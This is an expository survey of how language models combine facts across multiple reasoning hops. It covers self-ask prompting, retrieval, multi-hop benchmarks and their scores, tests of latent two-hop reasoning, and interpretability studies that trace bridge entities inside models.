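### Self-ask prompting

Press and colleagues, who named the compositionality gap, also proposed a prompt to narrow it. In self-ask prompting, the model writes a simpler question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original. Examples in the prompt show the model how to do this, so self-ask, like chain-of-thought prompting, changes only the text the model receives. *IterCOMP* (2026) credits the method with substantial gains on questions that require combining facts.

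Chain of thought and self-ask handle a question like "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", from the MuSiQue benchmark, differently. A chain of thought might start with a statement about Giles's death and continue reasoning from it. With self-ask, the model first writes "Where did Billy Giles die?" and answers with the name of a place, the bridge entity. It then writes a second question about the currency used there. Because each hop has its own question, a reader can see which hop failed.

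The format also made search engines more useful, since they can answer a question like "Where did Billy Giles die?" but may find no page that answers the original question. Talk to Books had failed on the oldest-justice question for the same reason. Later researchers combined self-questioning with retrieval, letting the model decide what to look up next while it worked on a problem.

### GPT-4 and reasoning models

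OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or the details of its training, so it is hard to attribute its improvement over GPT-3 to one kind of change. GPT-4 may have been larger, and it certainly had additional training stages, in which people rated its answers and OpenAI trained it to produce the kind they preferred.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, are easier to classify. They learn to write out their steps during training, so users no longer have to supply worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that teaching a model to reason from examples was expensive because people had to write many high-quality solutions. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for those solutions. The model tries a problem many times, writing its own steps, and the training procedure rewards attempts that end in the right answer. This makes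 the model more likely to use the methods that led to those attempts.

This training more directly addresses failures to combine facts than gaps in knowledge. Consistent with this, Khandelwal and Pavlick reported a smaller compositionality gap for o4-mini than for GPT-4o. But a model cannot work out the year an obscure person was born by reasoning alone. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require searching the web for both images and text, also tested models without tools. The reasoning model o4-mini got 7.33% right, GPT-4o 2.67%, and the much newer GPT-5.2 only 6.00%.

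### Search as an added tool

Unlike the four kinds of change that critics and researchers had debated, search leaves the network as it is and gives it access to facts it may never have learned.

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps. Its benchmark, FRAMES, has 824 questions that each require information from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and about 71% need two or three. The researchers left out yes-or-no questions so that models could not do well by guessing. One question asks who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won for best actor. A model with a search tool could work through it as follows.

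1. It searches for DiCaprio's award and finds that he received it in 2016.
2. It subtracts 16 and gets 2000.
3. It searches for the costume award at the 2000 ceremony and finds Lindy Hemming, for *Topsy-Turvy*.

Searching for the whole question is likely to return pages about DiCaprio, which do not mention Hemming. Krishna and colleagues showed how much this matters with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from May 2024. The scores are now out of date, but they still show how much each kind of help improved the answers, because they compare a single model under different conditions.

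| What Gemini 1.5 Pro received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 40.8% |
| The question and the two articles that best matched its wording | 45.2% |
| The question and the four best matches | 47.4% |
| Several rounds of searching and reasoning | 66% |
| All the articles that the question required | 72.9% |

The four best matches included only about 15% of the articles required to answer the questions. Searching in rounds raised the score most of the way to what the model achieved with every article supplied, since one round can turn up a name or date to use in the next. Even with every article, the model got 27% of the questions wrong. Around 80% of those errors were on questions that involved calculating, reading tables, or processing the result, such as converting a year to Roman numerals. FRAMES therefore tests several skills, and a wrong answer does not always mean that the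 model failed to join two facts.

Search can also check reasoning that a model has already written. *Rethinking with Retrieval* describes a method that compares each sentence of a model's reasoning with the most similar paragraph found by a search. The method then measures whether the paragraph supports or contradicts the sentence, and uses the results to choose the final answer.

In recent systems, the model directs the search. *HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026), a benchmark, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes some text, sends a query or opens a page, reads what comes back, and continues for up to 25 steps. It tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also tested a setup in which several copies of a model divide up the work, with one assigning tasks, another doing research and another writing up the result. All of these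 scores measure the model and its tools together.

### What the benchmarks demand

Researchers had built benchmarks of multi-step questions before large language models could answer them. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions that each require more than one Wikipedia document, including some that compare two things. In the easier of its two versions, a system receives ten articles, two of which contain the facts it needs (*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, 2020). In the harder version, it must find the right articles in Wikipedia.

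Systems could often answer such questions without combining facts. If the question asks for a film director and only one of the ten articles is about a director, a system may not need the other facts. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to rule out these shortcuts. They built 25,000 questions of two to four hops by joining single-fact questions in which the answer to one appears in the next. According to *ConRAG* (2026), they kept a combination only if each later question required the answer before it. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, some of them deliberately misleading. A model that could make only one hop scored 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier benchmarks, so the filtering had removed many of the shortcuts.

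BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, supplies no documents, so the model has to search the open web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, history and geography, with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes the task as a multi-hop search in which a model must gather evidence from several documents and verify it before answering.

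| Benchmark | What a question requires | What a system can consult |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Joining or comparing facts from different articles | Ten supplied articles, or all of Wikipedia |
| StrategyQA | Working out the steps, then a yes or no | Wikipedia in the original tests; nothing in those of Wei and colleagues |
| MuSiQue | Two to four hops, each dependent on an earlier one | Twenty supplied paragraphs |
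| FRAMES | Facts from 2 to 15 articles, often with a calculation | Nothing, supplied articles or search, depending on the test |
| BrowseComp | Finding and checking an obscure fact | The open web |

A score of 70% therefore means something very different on StrategyQA than on BrowseComp. A model with no stored facts and no documents could guess the right answer to about half of the StrategyQA questions, but to almost none of the BrowseComp questions.

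### Scores in 2026

Scores on BrowseComp have risen fastest. Its question writers made sure that existing systems failed on the questions, including ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long searches, so the first scores were bound to be low. By August 2026, the best score in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a compilation of reported results, was 91.2, for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sarvam-105B, the best of the Indian models, scored 49.5.

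These are reported scores, and the compilation does not show whether every model had the same tools or number of steps. Full runs are also expensive because each question requires many searches, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses a subset of 120 questions. With so few, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points in either direction, which makes comparison harder. Still, sampling error cannot explain a rise from systematic failure to about 90% in little more than a year.

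Adding images makes the task harder. *BrowseComp-V³* reported in February 2026 that people with a browser answered 68.03% of its questions correctly. With tools, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode answered 39.13%, Gemini 3 Pro 22.90%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode 18.33%. Without tools or its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 4.00%. On a separate score for the process of reaching an answer, GPT-5.2 got 66.05% and people got 82.93%. GPT-5.2 was much closer to people on the process than on the final answers, which fits a pattern of searches that go partly right and then miss something.

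When a model can consult documents, a correct answer does not prove that it used them. It may have learned one of the facts in training or found a shortcut. *REALHOP* (September 2026) describes a way to check. The test first gives a model all the evidence, then repeats the question with the passages for one hop removed at a time. If the answer is still correct, the model did not need the missing passages. One version tests DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 81 questions from FRAMES. FRAMES does not label its hops, however, so another model had to infer them, and an error in doing so could make a necessary fact look unnecessary.

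### Where models still failed

Most benchmarks score only the final answer. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built one with 967 four-hop questions that also tests each step. They started from two-hop questions in MuSiQue, had a language model extend them with facts from a database, and employed ten students to check and correct the result over about 300 hours.

Every question in the Omanic benchmark includes some mathematics, so the benchmark tests more than factual recall. One question asks which political party in the country of the author of the play *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many different three-person committees can be formed from seven people. The author is George Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, and the number of committees is 35, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

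Gu and colleagues asked each question both as multiple choice, with four options, and as free response, where the model's answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected wording.

| Model | Four choices, answer only | Four choices, written steps | Exact wording, answer only | Exact wording, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
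| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% | 17.8% | 36.0% |

Both formats can distort a model's score. With four choices, a model that guesses gets 25% on average, and the wrong choices may help it notice a mistake. The exact-wording test marks a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it differently, which is more likely in longer replies. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost points on this test when it wrote out its steps, but gained nearly 18 with four choices. The true share of questions these models could answer probably lies between the two sets of scores. Four years after Wei and colleagues' experiments, written steps still added 18 to 28 points on the multiple-choice version.

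The tests of single steps help to locate the failures. Gu and colleagues gave each model the correct answers to the earlier steps and asked for the next. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% of the four steps right. If its errors at different steps were independent, its chance of getting all four right would be

0.938 × 0.957 × 0.927 × 0.796 ≈ 0.66.

Its score on the complete questions was 70.8%, which is close to that figure, especially since some answers are right by luck despite a mistake in an earlier step. An error rate of a few percent per step can therefore explain much of the shortfall on long questions.

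Gu and colleagues also looked at questions whose single-hop parts a model had all answered correctly when asked separately. The models got only about 60% of these questions right when they had to answer immediately. Writing out steps added 21.9 points, which still left them failing on nearly a fifth. When a model got three of the single-hop questions wrong, written steps no longer helped. This fits the earlier results that a chain of thought helps a model use what it knows but cannot supply a missing fact.

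The last step was the weakest for all three models whose steps the researchers reported in detail. Only a minority of those failures came from earlier mistakes that the model carried forward. When models answered immediately, they got the last step wrong 33.0% of the time with their own earlier answers and 28.3% of the time with the correct ones. Gu and colleagues see this as a general bottleneck in combining several facts. The design of the questions may also be responsible. In the *Candida* example, the last step requires subtracting 35 from 1968 and then finding a party from its founding year, which is harder than naming the author of a play. A test that put the same kind of step in different positions could separate the two explanations.

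Further training on similar questions raised multiple-choice scores but did much less for answers in the model's own words. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 10,000 machine-written examples. Its multiple-choice score rose from 25.7%, no better than guessing, to 53.6%, and a round of reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Its score on the exact-wording test rose only from 9.3% to 11.8% after both stages. The training may have mainly improved the model's ability to choose among four answers.

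## Can a model combine two facts without writing out the steps?

Language models can combine two facts internally, but how often they succeed depends heavily on which facts are involved and how the model learned them. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. In other tests, models that could recall each fact almost perfectly did no better than chance at combining them. The ability is hard to measure because a model can give the right answer without combining the facts.

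### Right answers without combination

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without combining the two facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model that answers "the United States" may have found the year, 1984, and then the host of that year's Games. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in a great deal of text, and the model could produce the answer by association. It could also be guessing. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model that knew nothing about Johansson would do fairly well on questions like this by always answering "the United States."

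Other associations are less obvious. A model might answer the two-hop question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" without using the bridge entity, John Lennon. Articles about the song often mention Yoko Ono, so the model may have learned to connect the title directly with her name.

Open-book tests, which give the model text to read, have their own shortcuts. In HotpotQA, for example, a question about a film director may come with ten articles, only one of which is about a director, so a model can pick that article without working through the rest of the question. Min and colleagues found in 2019 that many HotpotQA questions can be solved in one hop, without combining two facts.

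Shortcuts can inflate a score considerably. If a model combines the facts on a share c of the questions, and shortcuts give the right answer on a share s of the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) · s.

If the model scores 60% and shortcuts work 30% of the time, it combines facts on about 43% of the questions. If shortcuts work half the time, it combines facts on 20% of them. Researchers rarely know how often shortcuts work, so they try to remove the questions that shortcuts can answer.

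One way to check whether a model needs both facts is to delete part of the question. For "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?", a researcher can leave out the band's name or the words about the record label. If the model still names the right founder, it didn't need both steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans used this filter in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* when they tested 19 models on real-world facts. They still did not treat the results as proof that a model had combined two facts, because it might have memorized the answer to the complete question.

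### The SOCRATES test

Sohee Yang and colleagues designed a test called SOCRATES to keep models from answering by association or guessing. It has 7,232 cases covering 17 types of relation. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and left out cases in which the first entity and the answer appeared together. They also removed cases that a model might guess or answer from part of the question.

The researchers tested 41 models from 9 families and measured latent composability, which is how often a model combines two facts correctly without writing out the steps, counting only questions where it knows both facts. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5 to 6% when it was a year. The bridge entity in the Johansson question is 1984, so it belongs to the type on which the models scored lowest.

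Ignorance therefore can't explain the difference, and the models did much better when they could write out their steps.

The researchers found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on question types with high latent composability. This helps locate the problem but doesn't explain why countries are easier than years. A likely reason is that people often write about countries in phrases that already involve a second step, such as "the capital of her home country" or "the currency they use there". Far fewer texts refer to a year indirectly and then state something else that happened in it. Training therefore gives a model more practice at using a country it has inferred than a year it has inferred.

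The search for shared documents was incomplete because companies do not publish all their training data. Any associations the filter missed would raise the scores, so the 80% for countries may be somewhat too high, but they are less likely to explain the low figure for years. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones have done better on similar questions.

### Joining invented facts

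Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing facts that could not have appeared in it. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They taught such facts to four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of text.

The experiment used 693 chains of this kind, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city.

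1. For 450 chains, the training data included both single facts and the combined question, answered once with written steps and once without. These examples showed the models how to combine facts.
2. For the other 243 chains, the models learned only the single facts. The researchers expressed each fact in 30 different ways so that the models would not merely memorize a sentence.
3. The test asked the combined questions for those 243 chains, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

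The models had learned the single facts and could usually answer the combined questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance. The researchers could also examine the answer probabilities of the two open models, Llama and Qwen. Neither gave the correct city noticeably more probability than a random city, so neither was close to the right answer.

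The order in which the models stored the facts does not seem to explain their failure. A Transformer processes its input through a series of layers, so it can use Hay's birthplace only if it retrieves that fact after the fact that Russ is married to Hay. But if the order were random and nothing else went wrong, the models should still have got about half the questions right. The researchers also tried forcing Llama to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and accuracy did not improve.

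The results were quite different when the model had seen the facts together, or when one of them was real.

| How Llama 3 8B got the two facts | Result without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, supplied in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented and learned in fine-tuning, second real | About 20% correct |

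For the last test, the researchers taught Llama facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked it who created her favourite language. Llama had learned before the experiment that Martin Odersky created Scala, but it had never seen his name connected with this fictional woman. To do better than chance, it had to combine the two facts.

Llama could recall over 99% of the invented first facts, but only about 65% of the real second facts. If it could combine two facts only when it could recall both, a score of 20% means that it combined them without writing out the steps in roughly 31% of those cases. This is an approximation because the researchers averaged over 63 kinds of question.

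Balesni and colleagues concluded that shortcuts could not explain the result. That may be slightly too strong for one of their 17 sets of facts, which gave people's countries of birth. In that set, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and a model might guess this from her Finnish surname. But a model could not guess someone's favourite programming language from a surname, so the general conclusion still seems right.

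A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model combined two facts if it learned both from the same document. If "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" always appear in consecutive sentences, the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing, the same kind of association as the one between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Accuracy fell when the researchers put facts about other people between the two sentences, and it was back at chance with ten other chains in between.

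### Is fine-tuning to blame?

The failure with two invented facts might be due more to fine-tuning than to language models themselves. In a model's original training, called pretraining, well-known entities appear in many contexts. Finland appears in statements about people born there, its capital, its language and its neighbours. In the experiment, Hay appeared in just two facts and one combined question. A model may need training on much more varied statements about an entity before it can link two facts through it.

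Balesni and colleagues gave some reasons to take their result seriously anyway. Their models did learn the facts well enough to reason about them in writing. Earlier research had also found that models trained to recall a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other, after both pretraining and fine-tuning. Still, they accepted that artificial experiments can make models look less capable than they are.

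Karmim and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They pretrained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and an employer. In a typical run, a model correctly answered 97% of the single-fact questions but about 1% of the two-hop questions. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the whole explanation.

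The researchers then added text that already combined two facts about some of the people, such as a statement of when someone's friend was born that did not name the friend. Two-hop accuracy for these people rose to between 54% and 76%, depending on the format, while it stayed at 1 or 2% for everyone else. Text that did name the friend made no difference by itself, even though it spelled out the whole chain.

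Karmim and colleagues suspect that their models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way of combining facts. If so, even the 76% may come partly from combined facts memorized from the added text. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Transformer on symbols instead of sentences, giving it every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations. The model could handle a new combination if its second fact had already appeared as the second hop of another combination, whether or not the first fact had ever appeared in one. If the model had seen the second fact only by itself, it failed, however long the training continued.

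This could explain why Llama failed with two invented facts but sometimes succeeded with one. "Martin Odersky created Scala" is a real fact, and Llama's pretraining data may well have included text that used it as a second step. Hay's birthplace was invented, so only the fine-tuning examples had used it that way, and they left out the chains in the test. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues used an eight-layer model and artificial symbols, and Balesni and colleagues did not check what Llama had read.

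It also suggests that a model could combine two facts that no text had brought together, provided it had practised combining the second fact with others. Karmim and colleagues' seemingly more pessimistic result does not necessarily contradict this. In their experiment, the people without combined text were linked only to one another, so the second fact in each of those chains had never been part of a combination either.

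### Facts that share a training sequence

Facts from separate documents can also appear in the same training sequence. Developers train a model on long sequences of text, and they often save computation by putting several short documents into one sequence, which is called document packing. Depending on the settings, the model may be able to relate words in one document to words in an earlier one.

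*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) examines how packing several documents into one training sequence affects closed-book answers. The researchers trained small Llama and Gemma models on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each packed sequence contained articles associated with the same question, including some that were irrelevant to the answer. The researchers then asked the models the questions without supplying the articles.

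Packing two articles into each sequence raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 64.3% to 72.3% on HotpotQA and from 66.5% to 77.8% on a second benchmark. But with ten articles per sequence, Gemma 2 2B did slightly worse on HotpotQA than with one, and it reproduced the articles' content much less accurately.

Packing gave Gemma little or no advantage when Prato and colleagues stopped the network from relating one article to another. Keeping the same groups of articles in the same order also removed the benefit. Gemma scored 58.6% on HotpotQA without packing, 57.0% with fixed groups, and 63.7% when the researchers regrouped the articles on every pass through the data.

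The study shows that a model can more easily recall and use related material after seeing it together in training, even if the articles themselves are separate. Despite the word "latent" in its title, it does not test whether models can combine facts without written steps, because the models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering. Models that answered without doing so performed worse.

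This complicates tests like SOCRATES, because a search of individual documents can't detect that two of them shared a training sequence. The effect is probably small in ordinary pretraining, where developers often pack documents at random and any particular pair will rarely share a sequence. It could be larger if a developer deliberately groups related documents.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt's more recent test, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, uses questions that chain together real but seemingly unrelated facts. One example asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by the sum of 1900 and the atomic number of technetium. Such combinations are unlikely to appear in anyone's writing, so a model probably hasn't learned a direct association between technetium and the prizewinner.

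He also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network performs some computation on each of them and may be able to use that computation to find the answer.

| Model and number of hops | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
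| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Filler improved the newer models' scores substantially, whereas a row of dots had raised LaMDA's score by only about two points in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiment. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler, and the model doesn't write any steps of its own with either method.

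These percentages include questions that depend on facts the model didn't know. Excluding those questions would probably change the newest models' scores only slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. GPT-4 may have known fewer of the facts, in which case its low scores understate its ability to combine the facts it did know.

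If Gemini had a 60% chance of making each join, its expected score on three-hop questions, which need two joins, would be 0.60² = 36%, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation predicts about 22% on four-hop questions, but all the models scored at or near chance. Accumulated errors alone therefore do not seem to explain why longer chains fail.

Scores also depended on what the questions were about. On a second set of two-hop questions, about facts Greenblatt considered more prominent, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31% on the first set, while Gemini scored 53%, down from 60%. The second set left out questions about award winners, and he suggests, without much confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling them.

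Scores were higher on Greenblatt's addition questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 correctly gave the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168) in all 128 attempts. For a harder question, the models had to name the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). With filler, Gemini got it right 80% of the time, but Opus 4.5 failed every time. Across larger sets of such questions, Gemini scored 89.0% on the sums and 36.0% when it had to name the matching element, while Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and 7.3%.

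Greenblatt thinks there is slightly under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning led him to significantly overestimate Gemini's performance. He limited replies to 20 tokens (words or fragments of words), which would leave little room for reasoning, and removing the limit hardly changed the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions also suggests that it was not writing out hidden steps.

Smaller models can still have difficulty combining facts when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt lists three people's birth years, along with three other people who were each born in the same year as one of them. The model must give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, were correct about 50%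 of the time, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. By contrast, Opus 4.5 followed two- and three-hop chains through Greenblatt's tables without error.

Gu and colleagues' four-hop benchmark offers some evidence about models from 2026. When models knew each of the individual facts, they answered about 60% of the questions correctly without written steps. However, each question came with four possible answers. If a model guessed at random whenever it failed to combine the facts, the earlier formula implies that it combined them on about 47% of the questions, and it may have got further help from the wrong options. Greenblatt's questions had no options, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. His figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, and should not be read as limits on what newer ones can do.

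### How much of the early success was combination?

Written steps account for much of what surprised people in 2022, including LaMDA's large gain on the sentences about sport. In those cases LaMDA combined the facts only after writing them out. Critics had argued that neural networks needed a way to store and use intermediate results, and a model's own output turned out to serve that purpose well.

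Combining facts internally probably contributed less than writing out the steps, at least for unfamiliar chains of facts. GPT-4, released a year after the first chain-of-thought experiments, still answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly without written steps. This conclusion doesn't extend to questions like the one about Ella Fitzgerald, because they resemble the sums that later models handled well.

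The contribution of association is the hardest to estimate. PaLM did much better than guessing on StrategyQA even without writing any steps. It may have combined facts on some of those questions and relied on learned associations for others. The benchmark's filter against RoBERTa could not rule out the use of associations, because PaLM was over a thousand times larger and was trained on far more text, so it could have learned many that RoBERTa had not.

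The SOCRATES results also give some support to the older argument about systematic thought. A person who can work out a country and then recall a fact about it can do the same with a year. Models that scored 80% when the intermediate answer was a country, but about 5% when it was a year, had not learned a general method of combining facts internally.

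## What happens inside the model when it combines facts?

When a model answers a two-hop question without writing out its steps, researchers can often find the bridge entity inside the network, and in some cases they can change the answer by replacing it. The model usually retrieves the bridge entity first and then uses it to look up the second fact. But for some questions that models answer, researchers find no trace of a bridge entity, and in longer chains the final answer can appear before the entities that should lead to it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models much smaller than today's best.

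### Layers and hidden states

A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads the list and adjusts its numbers. The list after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the hidden state at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the token. By the last layer, it contains the model's prediction of the next token.

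Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part, which processes each token separately and supplies much of the model's factual knowledge. While the model computes a single token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Writing out a step gets around this restriction, because the written token becomes part of the input and passes through every layer from the bottom.

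To see what a hidden state contains, researchers try to read it as words. The simplest method is the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here h is the hidden state, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model normally uses at the end to score every possible next token. Hugging Face's *J-Space* introduces the method with the question "What is the number of legs on the animal that spins webs?" If a model answers this in two hops, "spider" should score highly in some middle layer, before "eight" does near the end.

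The logit lens often gives nonsense in early layers, which represent information differently from the last one. Patchscopes, a more recent method, uses the model to generate a description of the hidden state. Researchers give the model a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by the letter x. They then replace the hidden state of x with the one they want to read. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the inserted state probably represented him.

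Neither method shows that the model uses what the researchers have found. To find out, they have to change a hidden state, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the answer changes. This is called patching when the new state comes from another layer or another prompt.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first identified Texas.

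Individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated concepts. So the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features. Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model chose its answer, and grouped features with similar meanings.

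1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the capital features together activated features that favour the word "Austin".

This diagram described the imitation, so the researchers checked it by changing the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

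The researchers also swapped Texas for California inside the model. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The sentence still contained the word "Dallas", so a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced this answer. The later part of the network must have found the capital of whichever state was represented. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate their features more strongly.

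Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, describes the model in this case as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The technical paper gives a more careful account, in which the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The experiment shows that a commercial model can combine two facts internally, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Anthropic says it took a few hours of human effort to understand how the model processed even a short prompt. Texas is also a very easy bridge entity, since the training text must have contained very many statements about it.

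### Why a bridge entity can arrive too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same process across many questions. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They tested six open models with between 6.9 and 70 billion parameters. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any prompt that a model still completed correctly when part of the prompt was left out. They compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

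With Patchscopes, they found a sequence that matches the Dallas case.

1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention moves this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, the hidden state at that last token comes to represent Yoko Ono, which the model gives as its answer.

When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5. Across the six models, the researchers could read the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, including many in which the model answered wrongly. This suggests that models often found the bridge entity but still failed to reach the right answer.

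Biran and colleagues propose that the model fails when it identifies the intermediate answer too late. Suppose a model can look up John Lennon's spouse only in layers 8 to 14. If it has identified Lennon by layer 7, it can use all of those layers. If it identifies him at layer 16, the remaining layers can't look up his spouse, however many there are. The model succeeds when asked directly for John Lennon's spouse because his name is in the input from the start.

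The timing of the bridge entity only partly supports this. In Llama 3 8B, the entity appeared at layer 8.9 for correct answers and 11.9 for wrong ones, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

Stronger evidence comes from a technique the researchers call back-patching. They recorded a hidden state from a later layer, then ran the same prompt again with that state inserted into an earlier layer, so the information passed through some of the layers a second time. This added no new facts to the model and required no training, but it corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token they patched. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model, it corrected 57 to 58%.

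In those percentages, a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some successes may be luck. The method can't be used to answer new questions without a way to choose the layers in advance, and Biran and colleagues thought that having the model write out its steps would work far better. But the result shows that in many of the failures, the model had the necessary facts and its later layers could not access them.

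The result for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, suggests that adding layers, at least up to 80, did not remove the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has since done much better at answering two-hop questions without writing out the steps. Researchers outside a company like Google cannot use back-patching on its models, because the test requires direct access to hidden states.

Biran and colleagues also say that models probably have other ways to combine facts. Later studies looked for questions on which models do not follow the sequence that Biran and colleagues described.

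### Questions with no visible bridge entity

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then a new item to complete. For instance, a prompt might list ten films, each followed by its director's year of birth, and end with *Cape Fear*, whose director, Martin Scorsese, was born in 1942. The researchers analysed items for which the model could supply both facts, and focused on those it also answered correctly.

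For some tasks, the intermediate answer was easy to see. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even though the final answer was correct. The visibility of the intermediate answer also differed between two arithmetic tasks that were identical except that the model first added 10 in one and 100 in the other.

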